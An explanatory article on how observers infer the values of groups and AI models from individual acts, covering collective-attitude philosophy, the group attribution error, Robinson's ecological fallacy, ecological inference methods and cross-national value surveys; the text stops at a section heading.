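# Inferring a Group's or an AI System's Values from Individual Behaviour

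## What does it mean to infer a group's or a model's values from behaviour?

Inferring values from behaviour means watching what someone does and concluding what they treat as better or worse. People do this every day with one another and with groups. For example, a journalist might write that a company cares about its customers, or a historian that a city prized learning. Since chatbots came into wide use, people have begun to describe AI models in the same way. In each case, the observer sees individual acts and draws a conclusion about the person, group or model as a whole. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and social psychologists have each studied part of this inference, and researchers who test language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own) now have to make it too.

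A visitor to an engineering firm might see three employees stay late to help a stranger whose car has broken down, and remark afterwards that it is a generous firm. A user might make three separate requests of a chatbot: to write a fake product review, to invent a quotation for a news story, and to explain how to disable a smoke alarm without the landlord noticing. If the chatbot declines all three, the user might conclude that the model values honesty and safety.

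Both may be right. But the visitor has watched three people out of several hundred and doesn't know how the firm treats its suppliers or spends its profits. The user has read three answers from one conversation, and the company that runs the chatbot may have instructed it to refuse such requests.

### Values, preferences, norms and levels

A value is a lasting tendency, across situations, to treat some kinds of outcome or conduct as better than others. A preference is narrower and ranks the options in a particular choice, such as helping the driver over catching the early train. A norm is a rule that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. The same act can come from any of these. An employee may have helped because generosity matters to her everywhere, because she had only a dull dinner to go to that evening, or because colleagues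 at this firm think badly of anyone who drives past.

The most important words in the definition of a value are "standing" and "across situations", and not everyone who writes about AI keeps to them. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems in which several AI agents work together, describes values both as a stable set of principles that guide conduct and as constructs that people and agents keep reshaping through practice and interaction. These descriptions are in tension. If a value changed with every interaction, an observer could learn little about the next act from past ones, so anyone who infers values from behaviour is assuming that values are at least partly stable.

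A claim's level of analysis is the unit it is about, which can be a single act, a person, a group, a model, or a system of several agents. "She helped the driver" is about an act, "she is generous" about a person, and "the firm is generous" about a group. The visitor saw acts and drew a conclusion about a group, which is two levels away.

### Three things that "the group values X" can mean

The visitor's remark can mean that most employees value generosity. It can also mean that the firm's rules and decisions favour generosity, as when it matches staff donations or has a lenient policy on late payment. Or it can mean that the firm is itself an agent, with generosity among its aims.

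The claim about most employees is the most familiar. It describes what the philosopher Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls an aggregate attitude, which is a summary of members' attitudes that an observer produces with some rule, such as taking the majority view or the average. People born in the same year can have an aggregate attitude even though they do nothing together and may never think of themselves as a group. An observer can produce the summary by asking people and counting their answers, or by inferring it from their behaviour. List's example of inferring it from behaviour is the Iowa Presidential Election Market, where people trade bets that pay one dollar if a given candidate wins and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the candidate has a 60% chance of winning expects an average payoff of 60 cents and will pay up to that much for the bet, so the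 market price indicates how likely traders think the candidate is to win.

That reading of the price assumes that traders care only about their expected payoff, not about risk. It also assumes that they are betting on the election itself, though List notes that they may well be betting on what other traders will think of it. Asking people directly does not entirely solve the problem, because answering a pollster is also behaviour, and respondents sometimes have a reason to misstate their views to swing the result.

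Even when a speaker plainly means to summarise what a group's members think, the sentence can leave unclear which members it covers and how large a share of them has to agree. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, compares two statements about Russia. The statement that in 1916 Russia believed Rasputin was evil is naturally about most Russians. The statement that in 1917 Russia believed Germany's demands at the Brest-Litovsk peace negotiations would be milder than they turned out to be is about a handful of diplomats. Similarly, "the firm" may mean everyone on the payroll or the four people who set the budget.

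A less obvious ambiguity is which of the members' opinions to count. Pettigrew imagines a hundred testers who watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through a hundred safety tests. Each tester believes that the batch passed ninety-nine of the tests but lacks that belief about one, which is different for each tester. As a result, nobody believes that the batch is safe, even though ninety-nine testers believe that it passed any given test. An observer who counts opinions about the batch's safety will report that the group does not believe it is safe, while an observer who counts opinions about each test will report that it does. Pettigrew thinks the second report is correct here, because people care about the testers' view of the batch mainly for what it reveals about the individual tests.

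A claim about a group's rules and decisions can be true whatever its members think. A trust deed that reserves money for children's hospitals favours children's health whether or not any present trustee cares much about it. Pettigrew makes a similar point about belief. A group can have official or unofficial rules that settle when it counts as believing something, even if it lacks the desires or the power to act that would make it an agent. One of his examples of an ambiguous sentence, that a university believes "women's labour is worth less than men's", is close to a statement of value. A speaker could mean that most of the staff hold this opinion, or could be describing a pay scale that nobody on the staff would defend.

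The claim that the firm itself holds the value is the most demanding. List calls this kind of attitude corporate, and he attributes it only to a collective that has goals, beliefs about its surroundings, and the capacity to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. The people who happen to be in Times Square at noon are not such a collective. A supreme court or a commercial company arguably is, though philosophers disagree about what kind of organisation it takes. List also recognises common attitudes, where every member holds the attitude, believes that every other member holds it, believes that every other member believes this, and so on. Claiming that a value is common in this sense is stronger than claiming that most members hold it, but neither claim requires the group to be an agent.

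Pettigrew concludes that people should stop ascribing beliefs to groups in this way, because listeners often cannot tell which meaning the speaker intends and may draw false conclusions from a true statement. With values, it is usually enough for the speaker to say what the evidence is about, such as "most of the staff I met" or "the firm's purchasing rules", so that the listener has much less to guess.

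### What might hold a value in an AI system

The user's remark about the chatbot is just as loose. "The model values honesty" could be about any of the following.

| What the claim is about | What the claim amounts to | What three refusals contribute |
|---|---|---|
| This answer | This reply put honesty ahead of the request | The reply is all the evidence anyone needs |
| This conversation | The chatbot kept to honesty throughout the exchange | Good evidence for the exchange so far, none about other conversations |
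| This persona (the character a model presents, by default or on instruction) | The character is honest wherever it appears | A small sample from one setting |
| The trained model (the fixed set of numbers that training leaves behind, which the program uses to compute every answer) | The model favours honesty under many wordings and in many characters | Very little, since the user met only one character |
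| A system of several agents | The agents, working together in their roles, favour honest outcomes | Almost nothing, since the user saw one chatbot working alone |

The three refusals are weaker evidence than three independent refusals would be, because a chatbot computes each answer from the whole conversation so far, including its earlier refusals.

The comparison with a firm fits a system of several agents better than it fits a single model judged by its answers. Employees have values of their own, but answers are only things the model did, so inferring a trained model's values from them is more like inferring a person's character from her acts. In either case, the user may mean only that most of the answers favour honesty, or may be making the much stronger claim that an agent holds honesty as an aim. List's definition of an agent does not require consciousness, and he accepts that a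 sufficiently sophisticated robot could meet it. He also accepts that a thermostat meets it trivially, so calling a model an agent does not show that it has anything as durable as a value.

Zeng and colleagues propose that values in a system of several agents can arise from how the agents interact and organise themselves, as well as from what designers put in. They suggest that a system built around separate roles and tasks may become decentralised, and so embody resistance to monopolies of power. Their survey offers this as a way of thinking about such systems and does not test it. The arrangement they describe resembles the trust deed in that it favours a certain outcome, whatever the agents inside it favour.

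### From part to whole and back again

Logicians have long had names for two mistakes that people make when they move between a thing and its parts. The fallacy of composition is to assume that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. One spectator at a cricket match who stands up gets a better view, but if everyone stands up, the crowd as a whole sees no better than before. The fallacy of division runs the other way. A school class may eat a great deal of ice cream while one of its pupils never touches it. (The ecological fallacy is a statistical cousin of division: it assumes that a relation found between groups also holds between individuals.)

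Some inferences from parts to a whole are sound. If every part of a machine has mass, the machine has mass, because its mass is the sum of the masses of its parts. But if every part weighs less than a kilogram, the machine may still weigh more than a kilogram, because enough light parts make a heavy machine. Anyone inferring a property of the whole from its parts therefore needs to know how the whole gets that property.

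Whether a group's values can be inferred from its members' values depends on what the claim about the group means. If every employee of a company values generosity, it follows that most do, but not that the company's rules favour generosity. A company full of generous people may have signed a loan agreement that forbids it to give money away, and a company of indifferent people may run a large donation scheme because it lowers the tax bill. To infer the rules from the employees' values, an observer would need to know who writes the rules and how much the writers' own values shape them.

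She also has a more basic difficulty, because she did not observe every employee. She is generalising from a sample of three to most of several hundred people, and the strength of that inference depends on how much the members vary. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) studied this kind of inference in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*. They asked 46 students, most of whom had taken no college course in statistics, to imagine landing on a little-known island and coming across a rare chemical element, a new species of bird and a member of a local tribe. The students read about one, three or twenty examples that all shared some property, then estimated what percentage of the whole kind would share it. When a single sample of the element conducted electricity, they readily concluded that nearly all of it would. They also generalised readily from one tribesman's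 skin colour. But body weight varies widely within most human groups, so one obese tribesman is weak evidence about the others.

Generosity surely varies among employees, much as body weight does, whereas conductivity barely varies among samples of a chemical element. A trained model resembles the element in that the same fixed numbers produce every answer. But its answers also depend on the wording of the request and on the character the model is told to play, and researchers have to measure how much they vary with each.

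### How people make these inferences in practice

Psychologists use the term "group attribution error" for the tendency to infer a group's character from one member, and also for the tendency to infer members' attitudes from a group decision.

Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett studied the first habit in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980). Their participants read a story about one welfare recipient. Some also saw figures showing that this person had been on welfare for about the usual length of time, while others saw figures showing that it had been much longer than normal. Participants came away with very negative opinions of welfare recipients in general, and being told that the case was untypical made little or no difference. Macmillan's textbook page on the experiment, *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, reports the same pattern and describes the person in the story as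 someone who abused the system. One case can reasonably shift an opinion a little, but it is harder to justify an equal shift after being told that the case is unusual.

Scott Allison and David Messick studied the second habit in *The group attribution error* (1985). They told participants about public decisions at the national, state or local level. In one version, a single leader had made the decision without a vote. In the other two, the decision had been made by popular vote, with either more than 90 percent or roughly half of the population voting. Participants took the outcome to reflect citizens' views in all three versions, even though a decision by one leader is no evidence of what citizens want.

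Later experiments isolated the effect by holding the members' votes constant and changing only the threshold needed to pass. In a 2001 replication, *Threat and the Group Attribution Error*, Corneille, Yzerbyt and colleagues gave Belgian psychology students a story about a small French town where the local section of the Front National, an extreme-right party, voted on whether to back night security patrols. Every student read that 57 percent of the section had voted in favour. Some read that the proposal needed 50 percent and passed, and others that it needed 67 percent and failed. The students then rated how favourable a typical member was towards the patrols, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 6.70 when the proposal passed and 5.63 when it failed. Since support was identical, the gap can only have come from the outcome.

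The size of the error varied with the party's support. When the story gave the party the support of 40 percent of the town, the ratings were 7.18 after a pass and 5.34 after a failure. When the party had only 4 percent, they were 6.12 and 5.93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Corneille and colleagues take this to mean that people read more unity and more extreme attitudes into a group that threatens them. With 16 students in each condition, the study provides only weak evidence that the error disappears when the party has little support. An earlier study by Allison and others had also found the error when the issue had little personal relevance but not when it was highly relevant. To explain the difference, Corneille and colleagues suggest that a threat to people's values works differently from a stake in the outcome, though they call this speculative.

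People make a similar mistake when judging individuals, which is relevant to the user who judged a model by three refusals. Nisbett and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment by Nisbett and Borgida in which subjects heard about a person who had failed to help someone apparently having an epileptic seizure. Some subjects also learned that most other people in the same situation had never helped, or had helped only after a long delay. This should have led them to blame the situation, but they blamed the person's character just as readily as subjects who assumed that most others had rushed to help.

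First impressions of this kind can last. In *Learning Too Much From Too Little*, Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues argue that false stereotypes about faces form from a few examples and persist because people do not sample enough afterwards. Familiarity with a group seems to protect against the error about its members. In follow-up work, Leila Worth and Scott Allison found that the error tends to disappear when people judge their own group, whose decisions they more often attribute to constraints such as its voting rules. For example, an employee who hears that their firm has cancelled its donations is likely to think the budget was tight, while an outsider is likely to think the staff are stingy.

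## Why can individuals and groups show opposite patterns?

The visitor to the engineering firm wanted to know how common one value is, but researchers often want to know whether two traits go together, such as valuing generosity and valuing thrift. Two traits can go together among individuals but not among groups, even when the data are accurate and cover everyone.

### Robinson's census figures

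The best-known demonstration is sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used 1930 US census figures for people aged ten and over. About 9.9 percent of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1 percent of the native-born. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that is positive when two things tend to occur together and negative when one tends to occur without the other. Among individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118.

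Robinson then treated each of the 48 states as a single case and correlated its percentage of foreign-born residents with its percentage of illiterate residents. This time the correlation was −0.526, and it was −0.619 when he used the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions instead of states. Anyone who had only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

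The sign flips because immigrants tended to settle in states where natives were more literate than elsewhere. An immigrant was more likely than a native to be illiterate, but immigrants made up only about 14 percent of the population, so a state's illiteracy rate depended mostly on its natives.

In Robinson's figures on race, the group and individual correlations have the same sign but differ greatly in size. About 16 percent of Black people were illiterate, against just under 3 percent of white people. The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states, and 0.946 across the nine divisions. About 84 percent of Black people were literate, but someone who took 0.946 as the correlation among individuals would think that race almost determined whether a person could read.

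An area's totals for two traits cannot show how those traits are related among its residents. In New England, the census counted 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. Those totals are consistent with any number of the Black residents being illiterate, from none to all. About 4,000 were, which can only be learned from a count that records both traits for the same person.

Robinson concluded that correlations between areas are no substitute for correlations between individuals. He knew that this cast doubt on well-known studies of voting, crime and birth rates, which were meant to learn about people rather than places. According to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, a test of later techniques, his paper and the spread of mass surveys led to a near collapse of research on aggregate data.

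In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) argue that researchers drew too strong a lesson from Robinson's work. They reanalysed the 1930 census with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of personal traits and of places at the same time. The model included each person's race and nativity, and whether their state had Jim Crow laws that segregated its schools. They found substantial differences in illiteracy between states that residents' race and nativity could not explain. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the relation between illiteracy and a person's race or nativity became considerably weaker.

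The segregation laws were strongly associated with illiteracy, especially among Black people. According to Harvard Medical School's account of the study, white people in those states were also more often illiterate. Robinson mentioned none of this, although segregation was in the news as he wrote and the census volume he used had a table of Black and white illiteracy by state two pages further on. His figure of 0.203 therefore partly reflects what states did to their residents. It is harder to say how much, because southern states also had other things in common, such as poverty.

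In 2009 Subramanian called Robinson's calculations "flawless". Two years later he, Manfred te Grotenhuis and Rob Eisinga reported that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. The corrected correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across states is about −0.46 instead of −0.53, so the reversal remains.

### Splitting a relation into two parts

A short piece of algebra explains how such reversals are possible. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it, take each person's distance above or below the average on one trait, multiply it by the same person's distance on the other trait, and average these products over everyone. (A correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and +1.) When people belong to groups, the covariance splits exactly into two parts:

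total covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance between group means

In symbols, Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | G)] + Cov(E[X | G], E[Y | G]), where G is the group and E is an average. Larger groups get more weight in both terms.

The two parts can have opposite signs. For example, three firms might each have three employees, who rate how much they value generosity and thrift on a scale from 0 to 10.

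| Firm | Employees' scores (generosity, thrift) | Firm's average |
|---|---|---|
| Accountancy practice | (2, 4), (4, 6), (6, 8) | (4, 6) |
| Bakery | (3, 3), (5, 5), (7, 7) | (5, 5) |
| Children's charity | (4, 2), (6, 4), (8, 6) | (6, 4) |

Inside each firm, one employee is 2 points below the firm's average on both traits, one is exactly average, and one is 2 points above on both. The products are 4, 0 and 4, so the covariance within each firm is 8/3. Between firms, the pattern is reversed. The accountancy practice is 1 point below the overall average on generosity and 1 point above it on thrift, while the charity is 1 point above on generosity and 1 point below on thrift. The products are −1, 0 and −1, so the covariance between firms is −2/3. The total covariance is 8/3 − 2/3 = 2.

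These figures give a correlation of +0.6 among the nine employees and −1 among the three firms. This could happen if some people rate every value highly, which makes generosity and thrift rise together inside each firm, while a children's charity attracts people who care more about giving money away than saving it.

Robinson published the same identity in terms of correlations and used it to work out when the correlation for areas would match the correlation for individuals. They match only if the correlation within areas is at least as strong as the correlation in the whole population. He thought this hardly ever happens, because people in the same area tend to resemble one another. He also showed that merging small areas into larger ones usually pushes the correlation further from zero, as it did when he merged states into divisions.

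### The error runs both ways

A researcher who has only the three firms' averages might conclude that generous people are less thrifty, an error called the ecological fallacy. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) traces the idea back at least to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, eleven years before Robinson's.

A researcher who has only the nine employees' scores, and doesn't know where each of them works, might conclude that firms with more generous staff also have thriftier staff. This mistake is called the atomistic fallacy. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for health services researchers, describes it as analysing an association among individuals and then wrongly inferring one among groups or organisations. It matters more here than the ecological fallacy, because inferring a group's values from its members'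 behaviour means reasoning from individuals to the group.

In the 2004 US presidential election, George W. Bush did better among rich voters than poor ones, but he did worse in rich states. He won 62 percent of voters with incomes above $200,000 and 36 percent of those with incomes of $15,000 or less. He also won the fifteen poorest states, while John Kerry won nine of the eleven wealthiest. An observer who knew only how income related to individual votes might have expected Bush to do best in the richest states.

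Reversals also occur with traits closer to values. *Mind the level* critiques two psychological studies that compared nations. It notes that one of them found a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across nations, while meta-analyses of individuals find a positive relation. The same study found a correlation of +0.28 between a nation's wealth and its suicide rate, but richer neighbourhoods almost everywhere have lower suicide rates than poorer ones. A neighbourhood is itself a group, so patterns can also reverse between small groups and large ones.

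Data from individuals is better evidence of a group's average than of how two traits are related across groups. The charity's average score for generosity is by definition the average of its employees' scores, so a fair sample of employees is good evidence of it. But we can't infer from the correlation between generosity and thrift in that sample whether charities that score high on generosity also score high on thrift. A researcher who knows where each person works can avoid this mistake by averaging the scores for each employer and comparing the averages. Researchers who compare countries on broad dimensions of value need to do the same.

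Simpson's paradox is closely related to the ecological fallacy. It occurs when a relation has one sign inside every group and the opposite sign among all the individuals taken together. Among the nine employees above, generosity and thrift rise together both inside each firm and overall, so the paradox does not occur. But suppose the firms were further apart, with the accountants averaging 2 for generosity and 8 for thrift, the charity workers averaging 8 and 2, and the spread inside each firm unchanged. The covariance between firms would then be −6, and adding the covariance of 8/3 within firms would give a total of −10/3. More generous employees would tend to be less thrifty across all nine, but more thrifty inside each firm.

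Both results are accurate, but they have different uses. An observer who wants to guess how thrifty a generous stranger is, without knowing where she works, should use the relation among all nine employees. If he wants to guess which of two charity workers is thriftier, he should use the relation within the charity. Researchers who pool chatbot conversations from many kinds of user can find the same reversal.

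### What group totals can still reveal

Researchers can always compute group averages from every individual's scores, but they cannot recover those scores from the averages alone. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, takes Robinson's basic lesson to be that group data can reveal associations among individuals only in very rare situations. Researchers still try to estimate facts about individuals from group data, which is known as ecological inference. They do so mostly because of elections, where officials publish the totals for each area but ballots are secret.

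Some conclusions need no assumptions. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people belong to group A and that 70 of the 100 endorse a value, but nobody recorded which 70. Even if all 40 people outside A endorse the value, the other 30 endorsers must belong to A. So at least half of A's 60 members endorse it, and all 60 might.

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this method of bounds in 1953. If x is the share of people who belong to A and y is the share who endorse the value, then the share of A's members who endorse it is at least (x + y − 1)/x, or zero if that is negative, and at most y/x, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

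The rates in the two groups also constrain each other. If a is the rate in A and b is the rate among everyone else, then 0.7 = 0.6a + 0.4b. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call this the accounting identity. This one equation has two unknowns, so the totals alone do not determine either rate, and either group could endorse the value more. If half of A endorses it, everyone outside A must endorse it, and if all of A endorses it, only a quarter of the others do.

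Totals for smaller units narrow the range. Suppose the 100 people work in two offices of 50. One office has 48 members of A and 40 endorsers, so between 38 and 40 of its A members endorse the value. The other has 12 members of A and 30 endorsers, so anywhere from none to all 12 of its A members endorse it. Across both offices, between 38 and 52 of the 60 A members endorse the value, or 63 to 87 percent. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first office, because at most two of its endorsers can be outside A.

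In practice the bounds are often too wide to be useful. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) narrowed them when comparing Covid-19 vaccination among Republicans and Democrats using US county data. They assumed that if Republicans are less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, then living among more Republicans also lowers vaccination within each party, through local policies and social norms. This gave a vaccination rate of 61 to 81 percent for Democrats and 33 to 56 percent for Republicans. The range for the gap between the parties was about 67 percent narrower than the bounds alone allow, and it excluded zero.

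Elzayn and colleagues had some evidence for their assumption, since both patterns appeared in about a million individual health records that they linked to voter registration. Robinson's data on immigrants show why such evidence is necessary. In the 1930 census, immigrants were more often illiterate than natives, but natives were less often illiterate in states with many immigrants. Someone who applied the same assumption to that census would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

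### Goodman's regression and King's method

The statistician Leo Goodman proposed a way to get a single estimate for each group instead of a range. The researcher plots each area as a point, with the share of its people who belong to A on the horizontal axis and the share who endorse the value on the vertical axis, then fits a straight line through the points. The line's height at 100 percent A is the estimate for A, and its height at 0 percent is the estimate for everyone else. If 38 percent endorse the value where A makes up 20 percent of the population, and 54 percent endorse it where A makes up 60 percent, the line gives estimates of 70 percent for A and 30 percent for everyone else.

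The method works if each group's rate is constant across areas, apart from variation unrelated to how many members of A live there. If people outside A also endorse the value more in places where A is large, the line is too steep, and the method wrongly attributes some of their endorsement to A. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that Goodman himself warned against assuming constancy.

Their illustration is the 1968 presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace won more than a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. Counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes in South Carolina but more in North Carolina, where Goodman's line would suggest that Black voters liked him better than white voters did. Yet in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3 percent of Black respondents who had voted said they had voted for him. White North Carolinians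 supported Wallace most where they had many Black neighbours, so their rate of support was not constant across counties.

A rival technique, the neighbourhood model, assumes instead that everyone in an area has the same rate whatever their group, and that groups differ only because they live in different places. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, despite the different assumptions, this model's estimate of the gap between two groups is always a scaled-down version of Goodman's. The two methods therefore always agree about which group has the higher rate, even when they are wrong, so researchers cannot use one to check the other on this point.

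The political scientist Gary King combined Goodman's regression with the bounds in his 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. In each area, the accounting identity restricts the two groups' rates to the pairs that fit the area's totals. King assumes that each area's true pair is a random draw from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100 percent. His method uses all the areas to estimate its centre and spread, and finds which of the possible pairs in each area are most likely. The averages of these local estimates, weighted by the number of people in each group, give the overall rates.

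Goodman's regression can produce impossible answers, such as a rate below zero, because it often extends its straight line far beyond any area in the data. King's estimates stay within the bounds, and his method also gives a separate estimate for each area. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2025) attributes these advantages to the distribution King's method assumes, which Goodman's regression doesn't use.

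Most criticism of King's method concerns its assumptions. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) notes that his basic model requires neighbouring areas to be no more alike than distant ones, which seems unlikely for most maps of political opinion. Kuriwaki and McCartan object that drawing every area's rates from one distribution, whatever the area's make-up, amounts to making the constancy assumption again. If white voters' support for Wallace depends on how many Black people live nearby, King's method goes wrong for the same reason as Goodman's.

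The statistician David Freedman and colleagues reviewed the book in 1998 and tested the method on data for which they knew the true answers. It did no better than Goodman's regression, and the neighbourhood model was more accurate than either. They also found that King's diagnostic checks did not distinguish cases where his method worked from those where it failed. The second finding is more serious, because a researcher with only group totals has no true answer to compare with. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, welcomed the review as a scholarly critique but disputed parts of its account of his work.

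Kuriwaki and McCartan show that a single unusual precinct can make both methods badly wrong. They invented 20 voting precincts in which the constancy assumption holds and the true rate in one group is 50.8 percent. Goodman's regression estimated 50.9 percent and King's method 51.1 percent. They then added one precinct where the group makes up 90 percent of the population and all its members vote the same way. The true rate rose to only 53 percent, but the regression's estimate was off by more than 40 percentage points, and King's was not much better.

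On real election data with known answers, every method tested tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups vote. This is partly because the estimates for Black voters depend heavily on majority-Black precincts, and Black voters there are not typical of Black voters elsewhere. These errors matter in practice because lawyers and expert witnesses regularly use these methods in Voting Rights Act cases.

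Kuriwaki and McCartan recommend comparing areas that are alike in other relevant ways, so that each group's rate has to be constant only among similar places. For the 1968 election, a researcher might compare only counties where enslaved people had made up a similar share of the population in 1860. Among these counties, White voters' support for Wallace might well be unrelated to the number of Black residents. But the counties also had similar Black populations in 1968, so the researcher would have almost no variation to fit a line to.

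## Are a society's values the average of its members' values?

Claims that one nation prizes equality and another honour usually rest on surveys. Researchers ask people in each country what matters to them personally, average the answers, and treat the averages as the countries' values. Because they then compare countries rather than individuals, they avoid the atomistic fallacy. But the averages summarise what individuals value, and "a society's values" may mean something else, such as what the society expects of its members.

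### How a survey produces a country's values

The European Social Survey asks random samples of people in some thirty countries how much they are like the person in each of 21 short descriptions, from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). One description is of someone who likes to show their abilities and be admired for what they do. Two or three descriptions cover each of ten values, so every respondent gets ten scores. Researchers now give similar questionnaires to language models.

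Researchers usually subtract a respondent's average answer from each of her scores, so that the corrected scores show which values she puts ahead of others. Without this correction, someone who sees herself in every description would seem to hold every value more strongly than someone who sees herself in none. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, make the correction, although they accept that a person's overall level of rating is meaningful, not just a habit of marking items high or low.

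A country's score on a value is the average of its respondents' scores, usually weighted so that the sample resembles the population. *Country's value priorities in health crisis*, a study of how severely Covid-19 hit different countries, used such averages from two surveys, one with 374,730 responses from 32 countries and the other with 129,182 responses from 57.

Countries' average ratings tend to put values in much the same order. *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (Hanel, 2018) summarises a comparison of more than 56 countries by Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi. People rated benevolence (loyalty and helpfulness) as most important, followed by self-direction (freedom and independence) and universalism (equality and wisdom). Power, tradition and stimulation came last. Even if one country values tradition more than another, tradition may still rank near the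 bottom in both.

### Separate dimensions for people and for countries

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede made such comparisons popular. He derived four dimensions from surveys of IBM employees in 40 countries between 1967 and 1973 (Ralston, Egri and colleagues, 2011), by looking for questions whose country averages rose and fell together. The dimensions are individualism, masculinity, power distance (how far people accept unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance (how far people are troubled by unclear situations). He found no matching dimensions among individuals.

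The accountancy practice, the bakery and the children's charity show how this can happen. Their averages line up on one dimension from thrift to generosity, but within each organisation, thriftier staff also tend to be more generous, so it would be a mistake to use that dimension as a personality scale for them. It would also be a mistake to call an individual manager "high in power distance" because her country is.

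Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, went further and wrote separate theories for individuals and societies. In *Studying Values* (Schwartz, 2011), he recalls that the theory of personal values came first and that the chance to develop one about societies arose unexpectedly. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) sets out the personal theory, with evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. It arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The order is conformity and tradition (which share a sector), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. A person who cares most about stimulation should therefore care a good deal about hedonism and self-direction, and little about security.

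Schwartz's theory of societies starts from three problems that any society has to solve: how closely individuals are bound to their groups, how to get people to behave responsibly, and how to treat the natural and social world. Each problem has two opposing solutions. A society can stress embeddedness in the group or personal autonomy, hierarchy or egalitarianism, and mastery of the world or harmony with it. Schwartz divides autonomy into intellectual and affective autonomy, which makes seven cultural values. He still measured them by averaging individuals' ratings.

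### Do the same values go together at both levels?

One theory would be enough if values had the same structure among people as among countries, a condition called isomorphism. Fischer, Vauclair, Schwartz and colleagues tested for isomorphism in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* (2010), using data from 53 and 66 countries.

Fischer and colleagues drew one map of values from individuals' answers and another from country averages. They used multidimensional scaling, which places values close together if their ratings tend to rise and fall together, and far apart if they don't. The orientation and size of such a map are arbitrary, so two maps can look different even when they contain the same pattern. The researchers therefore used generalized Procrustes analysis, which rotates, flips and rescales the maps until matching points are as close as possible, so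 any remaining distance is a difference in structure.

The two maps were substantially similar but not fully isomorphic. Part of the mismatch arose because a survey can include tens of thousands of people but only a few dozen countries, which makes the correlations behind the country map imprecise. With 53 countries, for example, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.03 to 0.53.

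Another part came from particular survey items that changed position between the maps. For example, suppose that few people prize both authority and humility. A society with a steep hierarchy might have many members who want to command and many others who are content to obey, so its averages for both values would be higher than elsewhere. Authority and humility would then be far apart on the map of individuals but close together on the map of countries.

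The similarity Fischer and colleagues found gives researchers some reason to use the same names for values at both levels. But a value may still relate to other things differently at each level, so researchers have to check each relation. *Cultural values*, a study of self-reported health, found the same relation at both levels. People who placed more weight on self-expression than on survival reported better health than others in their country, and countries that did so reported better health than other countries. The relation between religiosity and life satisfaction, however, can change sign between the two levels.

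### How much do people in the same country agree?

If culture determined people's values, compatriots would give similar ratings and countries' averages would be far apart. The intraclass correlation measures how close a set of data comes to this:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The intraclass correlation is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if people differ across countries but never within them. In practice it is usually close to 0. *What is important in evaluating health care quality?*, a comparison of patients' priorities in different countries, treats 0.15 as quite high and cites a median of 0.01 for more than a thousand measures from primary care.

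*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) looked at agreement on values in three data sets that each measured values differently.

| Survey | Respondents | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 41,968 students and teachers | 67 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 42,359 people in representative samples | 19, all European |
| World Values Survey | 84,887 people in representative samples | 62 |

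Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence as very important. Only conformity values showed the pattern expected of values that are part of a shared national culture. Fischer and Schwartz therefore reject strong claims that culture determines values.

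One objection is that people may rate themselves against their neighbours. A helpful person in a very helpful country might consider herself average and give a middling answer, which would hide a real difference between countries. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for national habits in using rating scales, and ruled out both as explanations.

A second objection is that people in different countries may agree about the word "freedom" but mean different things by it. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* examined the concrete examples people give of each value. In most cases, the examples also varied more within countries than between them, and people in one country could usually match examples from another to the right value.

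A low intraclass correlation can still be interpreted in two ways, because it is a ratio and doesn't show how much people disagree overall. Fischer and Schwartz stress that people in different countries agree on what matters most. *Burnout among psychotherapists*, which found a similar pattern among therapists in 12 European countries, interprets their results as showing that agreement on values is low even within each country.

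### Why a precise average says little about one person

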